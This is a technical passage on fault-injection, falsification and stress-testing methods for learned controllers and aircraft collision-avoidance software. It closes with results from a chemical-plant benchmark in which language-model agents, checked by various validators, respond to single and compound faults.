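In fault injection, a tester deliberately corrupts a signal or a component and compares the run with a fault-free run of the same scenario. *EAST* (2026), a framework for testing robots in simulation, writes an injection as y′ = ω(y, θ), where y is the signal or component, ω is the type of fault, θ holds its settings, and y′ is the corrupted version. For the acetone plant's pressure gauge, ω could be "add a constant error" and θ could be "−1.2 bar from minute four". *EAST* also records the random seeds so that anyone can reproduce the run. A compound-fault test is a list of these injections and an operator response.

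| Where the fault enters | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor output | The pressure gauge reads low | Every controller, alarm and display that uses the gauge |
| Controller input | The network receives old readings | The learned controller only |
| Actuator | The vent stays one-fifth open | The flow, while the command on the screen still looks right |
| Plant | The drum leaks | The liquid balance, and through it several readings |
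| Shared supply | One electrical supply fails | Every pump and instrument on that supply |
| Operator command | The standby pump starts late | The plant, and the operator's later decisions |

Moving a fault from one row to another can change the result. If the tester enters the low pressure reading at the controller's input instead of at the gauge, the operator's display stays correct, so the operator has no reason to close the vent.

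When a fault starts matters as much as where it occurs. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) delayed the accelerator-pedal signal in a vehicle simulation. The vehicle tolerated the delay during the first 120 seconds, but between 175 and 375 seconds it caused unacceptable engine speeds, so a test that injected the fault only at the start would have passed. A delayed engine-speed signal combined with a stuck pedal sensor also took the vehicle from safe to faulty behaviour.

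In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) injected noise and a slow drift towards zero into the vertical-speed and airspeed sensors of a conventional autopilot. Pairs of faults broke no requirement that a single fault had not broken. But except at the lowest noise level, each fault alone already broke two of the four requirements, those for settling time and steady-state error. The published results record only whether each requirement was met, so they cannot show whether a second fault made those violations worse.

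Adding two extra copies of each sensor and a voter made a single faulty copy harmless. When only two readings agree, the voter averages them, so if two copies drifted at the same rate, it would average their readings and discard the healthy one.

### Scoring near misses

Falsification searches for a run that violates a stated requirement. A pass or fail result is not informative enough to guide the search, so testers usually use a robustness score ρ, the signed distance to violating the requirement. The score is positive when the run meets the requirement, negative when the run violates it, and close to zero for a near miss.

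*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the score with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The score, ρ, is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. When the driver model presses the throttle fully and then releases it, the speed peaks at 119.6 and ρ is +0.42. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and ρ is −0.21, so the second run is a counterexample. If a plant has several requirements, the run's score is the lowest of their scores.

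The search then works as follows.

1. Choose faults, severities, onset times and operator responses within the permitted ranges.
2. Run the simulator and record the signals.
3. Calculate ρ for each requirement and keep the lowest value.
4. If ρ is negative, save the run and its random seeds as a counterexample.
5. Use the scores so far to choose values that should give a lower ρ, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

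The car near the cliff shows why the score helps. With its 110-metre margin, it stops with 40 metres to spare after a sensor error, 10 metres after losing half its braking, and 7.5 metres after the driver accelerates. A pass/fail test records three identical passes, but the scores show that the last two leave the least room, which suggests testing them together. When both happen, the car needs 53 metres more than it has to stop.

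Margins for different requirements need comparable scales. A margin of 0.5 bar is numerically smaller than one of 20 percentage points in drum level, but it may be safer. One remedy is to divide each margin by its value in normal operation.

Much of the recent work concerns step 5. A surrogate is a fast approximate model, fitted to completed runs, that predicts the scores of untried runs. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses one to place obstacles in the path of a simulated drone. The competition behind that work rewards tests that bring the drone close to an obstacle and differ from one another. Variety matters because searches tend to return many versions of one failure. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) screens tests in a simple simulator that is about ten times faster than the full one, which can take several minutes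 per flight.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead used a language model to propose the next run. The model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the signals at the moment when the score was lowest. This method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 standard requirements. For six of them, it found a violation in its first simulation every time, which a purely numerical search could hardly do because it starts with no information. The benchmarks are public, so the model's training data may have included them.

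The same tool's failures matter more for safety. On four requirements, it found no violations in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each, while a rival tool found violations in all ten of its attempts. One of the four requirements concerned a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, for which the rival needed about 45 simulations on average. On another neural-network benchmark, the language-model tool succeeded in one of ten attempts, while random sampling, with a larger budget, succeeded every time, after about 39 simulations on average. A search may find no violations because its method is unsuited to the problem, so testers should use at least two unrelated methods, one of them random sampling.

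A tester can also check a search method on a problem small enough to run in full. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this by running all 1,152 points of a test grid once to see what its adaptive method would have missed.

### The most probable path to failure

Falsification tends to return the most severe failure, which may need an absurd series of coincidences. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable one. A search program chooses a disturbance xₜ at each time step t, such as a gust or a pilot's command, and tries to maximise

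p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

subject to the run ending in failure. Each factor is the probability of that disturbance given the state sₜ of the simulation at the time.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search for the most probable failure as a reinforcement-learning problem. At each step the program receives a reward of log p(x | s), where x is the disturbance and s is the current state, so unlikely disturbances reduce the total more. At the end it receives a large bonus if the run failed, or a penalty equal to the run's distance from failure if it didn't. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable.

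They tested a prototype of ACAS X, a conventional automated system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. The team had it only as compiled software with a hidden internal state. The search therefore controlled the simulator's random seeds and could return to any earlier point by replaying them. It built a tree of seed sequences, spending more runs on promising branches while still trying neglected ones.

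The search ran 2,000 iterations of up to 50 steps for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In 18 encounters, it found a near mid-air collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison, plain random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to conflict, and the search was designed to cause one, so the 18% is not a collision rate.

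Few of the near-collisions had a single cause. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before one pilot responded, so that pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover. Some cases with three aircraft exposed a flaw in coordination. The aircraft exchanged messages in pairs, and on rare occasions all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem, so it is reassuring that the search found it.

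Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and searched for cases where only one failed. Among 27,000 paths for each comparison, they found 28 in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only the older system did. An engineer who has retrained a learned controller could use the same method to find what the new version does worse than the old one.

In later work, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found failures that were more probable, using less computing. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, adapted the tree search to software that predicts an aircraft's path, and found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baselines did. However, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems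 using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that such searches tend to settle on a single failure. Restarting the search from different conditions, with a penalty for failures that resemble those already found, helps it find more varied ones.

### Adding the operator to the search

In the ACAS X study, the search varied how pilots flew when they had no advisory. After an advisory, every simulated pilot obeyed it perfectly following a fixed delay of five seconds, or three for a later advisory. The search therefore did not cover late, partial or mistaken responses, which are the ones that accident records and the Halden crews give reason to test.

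To include them, the tester turns the fields of an operator entry, such as the delay, the action and the moment of reversal, into search variables and gives each value a probability. The logarithm of that probability is the plausibility penalty. For the car, suppose a sensor error has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per trip, half braking 1 in 10,000, and an accelerating driver 1 in 50. If the three are independent, the four failing combinations compare as follows.

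| What goes wrong | Distance to spare | Probability | Log₁₀ of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half braking and sensor error | −10 m | 1 in 10 million | −7.0 |
| Sensor error and driver accelerates | −12.5 m | 1 in 50,000 | −4.7 |
| Half braking and driver accelerates | −53 m | 1 in 500,000 | −5.7 |
| All three | −73 m | 1 in 500 million | −8.7 |

Falsification would select the last row because it has the worst score. Adaptive stress testing would select the sensor error combined with the accelerating driver, which is 10,000 times more probable than the last row.

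The penalty should depend on what the operator has seen. If the false distance also appears on the dashboard, the driver has a reason to accelerate, and the probability of accelerating after a sensor error might be 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 50. A penalty that ignores the display would then make this failure look ten times rarer than it is. As with the Halden estimates, these probabilities are better for ranking failures than for discarding them.

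For continuous variables such as turn rate, the calculation uses probability densities. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision, which can be compared with densities from similar runs but is not the probability of the near-collision.

### What a clean result permits

Suppose the tester stops searching, draws n runs at random, and sees no failures. As in the 20-driver test, the chance of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true probability of failure per run. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure probability that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

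p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 simulated runs produce no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000 runs. Supporting a limit of one failure per billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would need 342 years on one computer, or about four months on a thousand. The main doubt would then be whether the simulator was accurate to one part in a billion. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630, and if the engineers then change the controller, the count starts again from zero.

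The bound doesn't apply to a search that found nothing, because each run in a search depends on earlier ones. It also doesn't apply to a fixed test list, because the tests weren't chosen at random.

Even with random runs, the bound holds only for the distribution they came from. If one trip in 1,000 has a compound fault, 3,000 random trips will contain about three. If those three runs are clean, the controller could still fail in up to 63% of compound faults at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3)), so testers would learn little about these cases. They would learn more by including a compound fault in all 3,000 runs. If all are clean, the controller fails in at most about 1 in 1,000 such cases at the same confidence, and compound faults contribute at most about one failure per million trips. The per-trip figure also requires knowing how common compound faults are and drawing them in realistic proportions.

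### Estimating rare failures

Ordinary random sampling wastes nearly all its runs when failures are rare. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes two remedies. Importance sampling makes the failure more likely and corrects for this afterwards, while splitting copies the runs that get closest to failure.

Importance sampling multiplies each failing run by a weight,

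w = true probability of the run's conditions ÷ probability with which the tester sampled them,

and averages these weights over all runs, counting each safe run as zero. In the car example, the tester can give each of the three problems a 50% chance instead of its true probability. The car fails whenever at least two are present, so half of all runs now fail. Each failing row of the table comes up in one run in eight, and its weight is therefore about eight times its true probability. For the sensor error and the accelerating driver, the weight is about 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00016.

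In 800 runs, each failing combination appears about 100 times. Adding the weights and dividing by 800 gives a failure probability of about 0.000022, or 1 in 45,000 trips, with a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need more than six million trips for the same precision.

A poorly chosen sampling distribution can make the estimate badly wrong. If the tester injects only equipment faults and never lets the driver accelerate, the same method gives an estimate of about 1 in 10 million, which is more than 200 times too low. The standard error doesn't reveal this because it measures only the variation among the completed runs. The sampling distribution needs to give every failing combination some chance of appearing, including those that depend on what people do.

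*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies the idea to safety envelopes. It samples starting states within a proposed set, estimates how many lead to failure, and gives a statistical guarantee from a finite number of runs. This could help where an envelope has too many variables to compute exactly, although the guarantee allows a small part of the set to be unsafe.

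Multilevel splitting suits failures that build up gradually, such as an overfilling drum. The tester sets a series of levels, starts M runs, and saves the complete state of each run that reaches the first level. The next M runs start from those saved states, and so on. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives the estimate as

p = (S₀/M) × (S₁/M) × (S₂/M) × …,

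where each S is the number of runs that reached the next level. If one run in ten does so at each of six levels, 6,000 partial runs are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million, though only roughly.

The saved state must include the controller's memory and any weights it has adapted, as well as what the simulated operator believes and how much of the operator's delay remains. The simulation must also have some randomness after each restart, because if the faults, the delay and the sensor noise are all fixed at the start, every copy follows the same path and splitting achieves nothing.

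### When the simulator is wrong

A search for low scores can also find failures caused by errors in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that learned policies can perform well in simulation by exploiting inaccurate models and odd corner cases. A falsifier can exploit the same flaws to make a controller fail. Failures are suspicious if they cluster at the extremes of the permitted ranges, disappear when the tester halves the simulator's time step, or break a physical law, as when a drum loses more liquid than flows out. The tester should repeat every important failure with a smaller time step and, if possible, in an independently built simulator.

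Missed failures are harder to notice because they look like passes. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) measured both kinds of error on a small rover that a neural network steers using camera images. Its search adds small patches of noise to the images, concentrating on the regions that most influence the steering. In simulation, a median of 70% of the resulting patterns drove the rover off its track, compared with 54% for an unguided search. The researchers then tried 60 patterns on the real rover and compared each result with two simulated runs.

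| | Real rover failed | Real rover stayed on track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulation stayed on track | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 95% of the comparisons in which the simulation failed, but also in 28 of the 59 (47%) in which the simulation passed. That second proportion would be lower for ordinary images, since these were designed through a search to cause failures. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of the failures that the simulation missed. The experiment is still a clear warning against treating a simulated pass as evidence of safety on hardware.

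A simulator can also reproduce the overall pattern of failures while getting individual runs wrong. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared a robot-arm policy trained and tested in simulation with one trained and tested on the real arm. On familiar objects, inaccurate placement caused 62% of simulated failures and 69% of real ones. But matched runs had the same outcome only 66% of the time, and when both failed, the type of failure matched in 47% of cases. Some of this disagreement comes from training the policies separately. Still, falsification depends on individual runs, so matching the overall pattern is not enough to validate a simulator for that use.

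Hardware trials should include scenarios that the controller passed in simulation, especially near misses, as well as those it failed. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) searches the simulator and the real system together and has found failures that occur only in the real one. According to *Physical AI*, combining simulated and real trials gives a similarly precise estimate of real performance with 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials. That would reduce 400 trials to 300 or 320, which is helpful but nowhere near enough to support a claim about very rare failures. If a plant can't safely be pushed to its limits, the tester may have to compare the simulator with records of past upsets and with bench tests of single components.

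### Implausible operators and hopeless cases

In some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot flew in the opposite direction to the advisory for the whole response delay and then obeyed it. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Pilots rarely do either. The simulator also left out the traffic alerts that would have warned pilots several seconds earlier, so it made the sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are.

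Implausible simulated operators usually act without a trigger or reverse an action when no reading has changed. The tester can require a trigger for every action, add missing alerts to the simulation, and show the remaining cases to experienced operators. Cases that these operators call odd but possible are worth keeping, since one of the Halden crews departed from the procedures.

Some failures would defeat any controller. Lee and colleagues mention an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, and they could not tell whether some of their three-aircraft encounters had any safe solution. One sign of such a case is that very different controllers all fail in the same run. To check, the tester can replay the run and use an optimiser, given every fault and human action in advance, to search for commands that would have saved the plant. If the envelope calculation proves that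 no such commands exist, changing the controller would not have helped. For example, a car that first detects the edge 40 metres ahead at 20 m/s needs a longer-range sensor or a lower speed.

Even if the optimiser finds a solution, the controller is not necessarily flawed, because the optimiser's inputs included which brake would fail, while the controller had to act on its measurements. A fairer comparison is with the best rule that uses only those measurements.

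### Tests that the controller has already seen

Failures found by a search make good training material. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses falsification to train a ship controller. But once engineers train or tune a controller on a set of tests, passing them again is weak evidence of its safety. Suppose a controller fails five of 3,000 random runs, the engineers retrain it on those five, and it then passes all 3,000. The 3/n bound no longer applies, because the engineers changed the controller until it passed those runs.

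If the controller passes every stored counterexample but a search with new seeds finds failures as quickly as before, it has learned to pass those tests without learning the broader task. Engineers can keep the old counterexamples to catch relapses, but the final evidence needs new random runs and a separate search by people who had no part in the training. That search needs to use a different method and include some fault combinations that were absent from training. If it leads to more retraining, its tests join the old set and the next version needs new ones.

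## What tests of learned controllers have found

Most published tests of learned controllers inject one fault, involve no people, and measure how well the controller performs its normal task. A few add a second fault, and NASA has flown adaptive controllers with a pilot on board and a simulated failure. The largest set of compound-fault runs comes from the acetone plant, where language models act as the operators.

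### One fault at a time

Killian Dally and Erik-Jan van Kampen of Delft University of Technology published one of the broader single-fault tests in 2022. They used reinforcement learning to train a flight controller for a simulated jet, then tested it in six failure cases. These included a rudder jammed 15 degrees off centre, ailerons that were 70% less effective, icing, and a centre of gravity too far back. The aircraft stayed stable and completed a climbing turn each time.

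The main score was tracking error, the difference between the commanded and the actual flight path. It measures performance, but an aircraft can track well with its controls almost at their limits. A pilot keeps an aircraft with a jammed rudder straight mainly by banking it with the ailerons, so weak ailerons would make this much harder. The six cases test these two faults separately.

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, leave the trained network unchanged and add a correction to each command. They build the correction from the difference between the robot's joint movements and those recorded when the same network ran without faults. The correction has a fixed maximum size, a gate blocks it when it opposes the network's command overall, and its influence increases only if the robot's reward stays low for some time.

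The tests used simulated walking robots, with one type of fault per run. The table gives average scores over 30 runs for a two-legged runner (the "half-cheetah") and a humanoid.

| Robot and fault | Network alone | Network trained with faults | Network with a fault estimator | Network with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, weak motors | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
| Half-cheetah, stiffer joints | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
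| Half-cheetah, more ground friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
| Humanoid, weak motors | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 | 13,981 |
| Humanoid, stiffer joints | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid, more ground friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 9,265 | 19,825 |

The correction improved on the unaided network in all six rows, although individual humanoid runs varied widely. Training with faults was less reliable. In two of its three rows, the half-cheetah performed worse with fault training than without it, even though the test faults came from the same families as the training faults.

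The fault estimator did best on two of the half-cheetah's faults, but it could not represent a compound fault, such as weak motors combined with stiff joints. It describes the robot's condition using exactly one fault type from a list and a single number for severity.

The score is total reward, which mostly reflects how fast the robot moves forward. Unlike the half-cheetah's score, the humanoid's also partly reflects falls, because a humanoid run ends when the robot falls. Under some severe faults, the ant-like and humanoid robots performed worse with the correction than with the network alone. When Jayasinghe and colleagues weakened all the humanoid's motors, it collapsed almost immediately with or without the correction, so they limited the motor and joint faults to the hips, knees and ankles. They left combinations of weakened joints to future work.

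Some learned controllers have not reached even this stage. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to move the control rods of a simulated nuclear reactor. After 100,000 training examples, the model brought the power to within 1% of the target in 92% of runs, up from 6% after 1,000 examples. About 95% of its manoeuvres moved a single bank of rods. They say the work does not yet address sensor faults or abnormal operation. A jammed rod bank would be a sensible first test, since the controller rarely moves more than one bank.

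### A pilot and an adapting aircraft

The best evidence on a fault combined with a human response still comes from flights of NASA's modified F-15B, which John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes described in 2007. Software froze one of the aircraft's two stabilators, the horizontal tail surfaces, while pilots flew in formation with another aircraft. The pilots flew this task with and without the neural network adapting.

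The stabilators move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to help roll it. When one is frozen, a pitch command also causes some roll, and the pilot and the adapting aircraft tended to oscillate in roll.

Two corrections that would each work alone can conflict when made together. As a simplified example, suppose a fault halves the aircraft's response to the stick. The pilot notices and moves the stick twice as far, while the adaptive controller detects the same loss and doubles its output. The aircraft now responds at 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 times the intended rate, so the pilot and the controller both reduce their commands, perhaps too far.

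NASA later flew three simpler adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18. The simplest adjusted one parameter for pitch and one for roll, and the most complex adjusted two for each. Two pilots compared them with the conventional controller they were added to, under simulated failures that ranged from reduced stability to strong coupling between pitch and roll. Some tasks required precise flying, to expose conflicts between the pilot and the adaptive controller.

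These tests assessed handling qualities, meaning how well a pilot can do a task and how much effort it takes. Handling qualities are a closer measure of safety than tracking error, because a pilot whose full attention is on flying the aircraft has none left for a second problem. But they do not show how close the aircraft came to the edge of its envelope. The pilots could also switch off the experiment and return to a healthy aircraft, which a crew in a real emergency cannot do.

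### Two faults and no operator

In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) simulated a spacecraft that turns by changing the speed of four reaction wheels. One wheel lost half its effectiveness from second 10 to second 25, and another lost three-quarters from second 20 to second 50, so the faults overlapped for five seconds.

In one method, a neural network trained on simulated faults adds its command to that of a conventional controller. Before deployment, the method makes small random changes to each layer and measures their effect on tracking error. It then selects the layer whose changes reduce the error most (or increase it least) and adapts only that layer during operation. In the simulated case, adapting the fourth of six layers gave a smaller tracking error than adapting the first, the fifth or none.

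Adding a fault diagnosis had mixed effects. The diagnosis estimated the first wheel's loss at 40% when it was 50%, and tracking improved, but it estimated the second wheel's loss at 45% when it was 75%, and tracking got worse. With compound faults, a diagnoser has to estimate more quantities, and this case suggests one bad estimate can undo the benefit of a good one.

The accompanying proof shows that the tracking error eventually stays within a bound, but the bound depends on unknown quantities and is not tied to a limit on where the spacecraft may point. The proof also assumes that every wheel keeps some of its effectiveness, and its equations leave out the limit on each wheel's torque. Taheri and colleagues did not report separate runs with each wheel fault alone, so their case shows that the controller can operate through two faults, but not how much the second fault worsened its performance.

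Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, tested a longer chain of problems. Their simulated submarine reactor has already lost its coolant pumps, so hot water rises and cooler water sinks to keep the coolant moving. Eight heaters stand in for the reactor's power, and the controller switches them on and off. At each step it receives the reward

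r = n − c if the temperature is at or above the limit, and r = n otherwise,

where n is the number of heaters switched on and c is a fixed penalty.

This reward penalizes exceeding the safety limit, but the reward for power can outweigh the penalty. If the penalty c were 5, running all eight heaters above the limit would score 3 points, more than running two heaters safely. A penalty above 8 would remove the incentive to exceed the limit within a single step.

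In one plotted run, the reactor tilted by 35 degrees at step 450, and a heat exchanger lost some cooling capacity at step 580. The controller switched off more heaters after each event. It receives only the tilt and recent temperatures, so it did not need to diagnose the heat exchanger. This is encouraging for faults that show up as a higher temperature and can be remedied by reducing heat.

A temperature sensor that reads low could remove that protection. Montana and colleagues trained the controller with measurement errors of up to 1 kelvin, chosen to make its decision as uncertain as possible. When they made the errors larger, the temperature exceeded the limit, although the controller still did better than one trained without such errors. They did not report how the controller handled these errors together with the heat-exchanger fault. The tilt and the cooling fault were independent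 events in the test, so "cascading" here means that one came after the other.

### Language models as plant operators

In the acetone plant, Vyas and Mercangöz tested ten scenarios with one fault and ten with two or three. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20. The exceptions were a restricted reactor outlet and a heater stuck at full output.

When the monitoring software or an alarm reports a problem, the agent works through the following steps.

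1. A diagnoser ranks the likely faults.
2. The software retrieves related equipment, limits and possible remedies from a database about the plant.
3. A language model proposes up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump, reducing the feed or changing a controller's target.
4. A validator accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection the model can try again, up to four attempts in total.

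The main comparison is between five arrangements for step 4.

| Validator | Test that a proposal must pass | If no proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The plant's interface can execute the command | No command |
| LLM judge | The same language model, in a second call, approves it | No new command |
| Digital twin | A 30-minute simulation shows recovery | The best proposal, if it beats doing nothing |
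| ADMIT rules | The agent's record has valid evidence, a relevant hazard, authority and the right procedure | No new command |
| ADMIT with projection | The rules, plus a 30-minute simulation that stays within limits | No new command |

ADMIT stands for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions. Its projection calculates a margin for each measured quantity. For an upper limit L, a current value s and a normal value s₀, the margin is

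m = (L − s)/(L − s₀),

which is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The validator rejects a proposal if it would cross a limit or reduce the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing.

For example, the column pressure is normally 1.0 bar, and a protective trip occurs at 1.35 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.21 bar with no action, the smallest margin is 0.4. A proposal that lets it reach 1.25 bar has a margin of 0.29 and passes, but one that lets it reach 1.30 bar has a margin of 0.14 and fails.

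This rule cannot approve a command that delays a trip without preventing it. If the plant would trip in five minutes without action and in 25 minutes with the command, the projection rejects the command. The digital twin can accept it because its fallback ranks a later trip above an earlier one. The extra 20 minutes could be very useful to a human crew.

The next table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

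| Language model | None | LLM judge | Digital twin | ADMIT rules | ADMIT with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it made one decision per fault episode unless a new high-priority alarm or pump failure occurred. The two protocols also used different diagnosers and gave the agent different feedback, so the difference between the GPT-5 nano rows has no single clear cause.

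Every arrangement did better than leaving the plant alone, but the validators are harder to rank because Vyas and Mercangöz ran each case only once. The drop from nine stops to five would be the strongest evidence of a difference if four scenarios changed from a stop to a recovery and none changed the other way. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight.

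Llama's improvement, from 13 stops to seven, is more convincing, but filtering out bad commands does not seem to explain all of it. Without a validator, Llama did nothing in the four scenarios where a single pump stopped. With the ADMIT rules, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes each time. A filter cannot produce a command the model never proposed. The form the agent had to complete, or the specific feedback after a rejection, may have led it to the right command. Vyas and colleagues had argued in their tutorial that structured feedback helps an agent find an acceptable action much faster than a plain rejection does.

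In a separate test of the ADMIT rules, a program submitted a deliberately inadmissible command in each of the 20 scenarios, and the rules blocked 12. Of the blocked commands, four would have bypassed a protective function, six would have triggered emergency cooling or pressure release without the required evidence, and two would have skipped steps in a procedure. The other eight got through, so engineers should not rely on the rules as the only barrier.

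### How much difference a second fault made

In the unattended runs, the extra faults delay the trip by less than a minute. The first fault occurs at minute 10 of the simulation, and a leaking reflux drum alone trips the plant at minute 46.2. With a false reading from the reactor's pressure gauge as well, the trip comes at minute 46.7. With a stopped product pump, it comes at minute 46.8.

Some faults start later than others, so the single-fault trip times need adjusting by adding the delay before each fault begins in the combination. The table below compares the earliest adjusted time with the trip time for the combination. All times are in minutes after the first fault.

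| Combination | Earliest trip expected from one fault alone | Actual trip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pressure reading, bottoms pump stops | 41.7 | 39.9 | −1.8 |
| Heater stuck on, product pump stops | 12.4 | 11.9 | −0.5 |
| Restricted vent, reflux pump stops | 11.9 | 11.9 | 0 |
| False pressure reading, drum leak | 38.2 | 36.7 | −1.5 |
| Condenser cooling lost, reflux pump stops | 9.9 | 10.4 | +0.5 |
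| Restricted vent, false pressure reading | 167.8 | 166.5 | −1.3 |
| Drum leak, product pump stops | 16.4 | 36.8 | +20.4 |
| Restricted vent, product and bottoms pumps stop | 14.4 | 14.9 | +0.5 |
| Condenser cooling lost, false pressure reading, reflux pump stops | 9.9 | 10.4 | +0.5 |
| Condenser cooling lost, reflux pump stops, drum leak | 8.9 | 9.3 | +0.4 |

In nine of the ten combinations, the additional faults brought the trip forward by less than two minutes, so the fastest fault predicts the unattended trip time well. In the leak and product-pump combination, the two faults offset each other and the trip came 20 minutes later.

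This differs from the braking car, where every problem used up the same stopping distance. In the plant, many faults fill or empty different vessels, and the first vessel to reach its limit stops the plant. Two leaks in the same drum, however, would lower its level faster than either leak alone.

Trip times are also a poor guide to whether an operator can recover the plant. The plant trips only half a minute later when the reflux pump and condenser cooling fail together than when the pump fails alone, so the operator has about the same time to respond. Starting the standby pump usually recovers the plant if only the pump has failed. It does not work if cooling is also lost, because the condenser no longer makes enough liquid to refill the drum, and the standby can return liquid to the column only until the drum is empty.

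Seven scenarios were hard for nearly every agent. Two were single faults, the loss of condenser cooling and the drum leak. The other five were compound faults that included at least one of those two. The five compound faults that included neither were not in this group. In this benchmark, the single-fault results were therefore enough to predict which compound faults would be hard.

This evidence supports single-fault testing, but it covers few combinations. The ten faults used in the scenarios can form 45 pairs and 120 triples. The benchmark includes seven of the pairs and three of the triples, each with one set of starting times. Vyas and Mercangöz chose four of the pairs so that the faults would affect different units or control functions. The stopped feed pump and the restricted reactor outlet never appear in a combination.

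Only five cases tested whether faults that are easy alone can be hard together. Even if those five had been chosen at random, finding no hard case among them would show only that, at 95% confidence, no more than 45% of such combinations are hard.

### When the correction does the damage

The clearest harmful correction came during the drum leak. An agent without a validator lowered the target for the drum's liquid level while the drum was leaking, so the level controller drew off more liquid. The plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes if the agent had done nothing.

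No added equipment fault in the benchmark had nearly as large an effect as the wrong command. The comparison shows that the plant can be much more sensitive to a wrong command than to a second fault, but it uses one run of one agent, so it does not show how often such errors happen. Tests that added faults in pairs but left out the operator would have missed the most damaging change in these results.

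With the digital twin, the same language model cut the plant's feed and raised the temperature target at the top of the column. The higher target reduced the reflux flow and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

When the hydrogen vent was restricted, the harm from the agents' actions took longer to appear. Unattended, the plant tripped at minute 178. Two agents, one with no validator and the other with the LLM judge, kept it running past that point by repeatedly cutting the feed and changing the reactor's pressure target. The simulator removed the fault at about minute 188, but the plant still tripped in both runs, at about minutes 237 and 246, when the drum ran low. The agents' own adjustments had upset the rest of the plant, but a test that ended when the fault cleared would have recorded both runs as successes.

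More information did not reliably prevent such errors. Vyas and Mercangöz selected six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed and gave the agent extra material, including an operating manual and descriptions of how the process behaves. Under the best of these conditions, the agent avoided a stop in four of 12 runs. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing more reflux while the drum was draining. The Halden crews who kept trying to restore their normal water supply were similarly persistent, but two similar mistakes are not evidence that the models generally behave like human operators.

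The LLM judge offered little protection because the same model wrote and reviewed each proposal, so a misunderstanding of the process could affect both steps. Over repeated decisions, the judge approved some commands that preceded a trip and rejected others that could have helped.

### What the stop count leaves out

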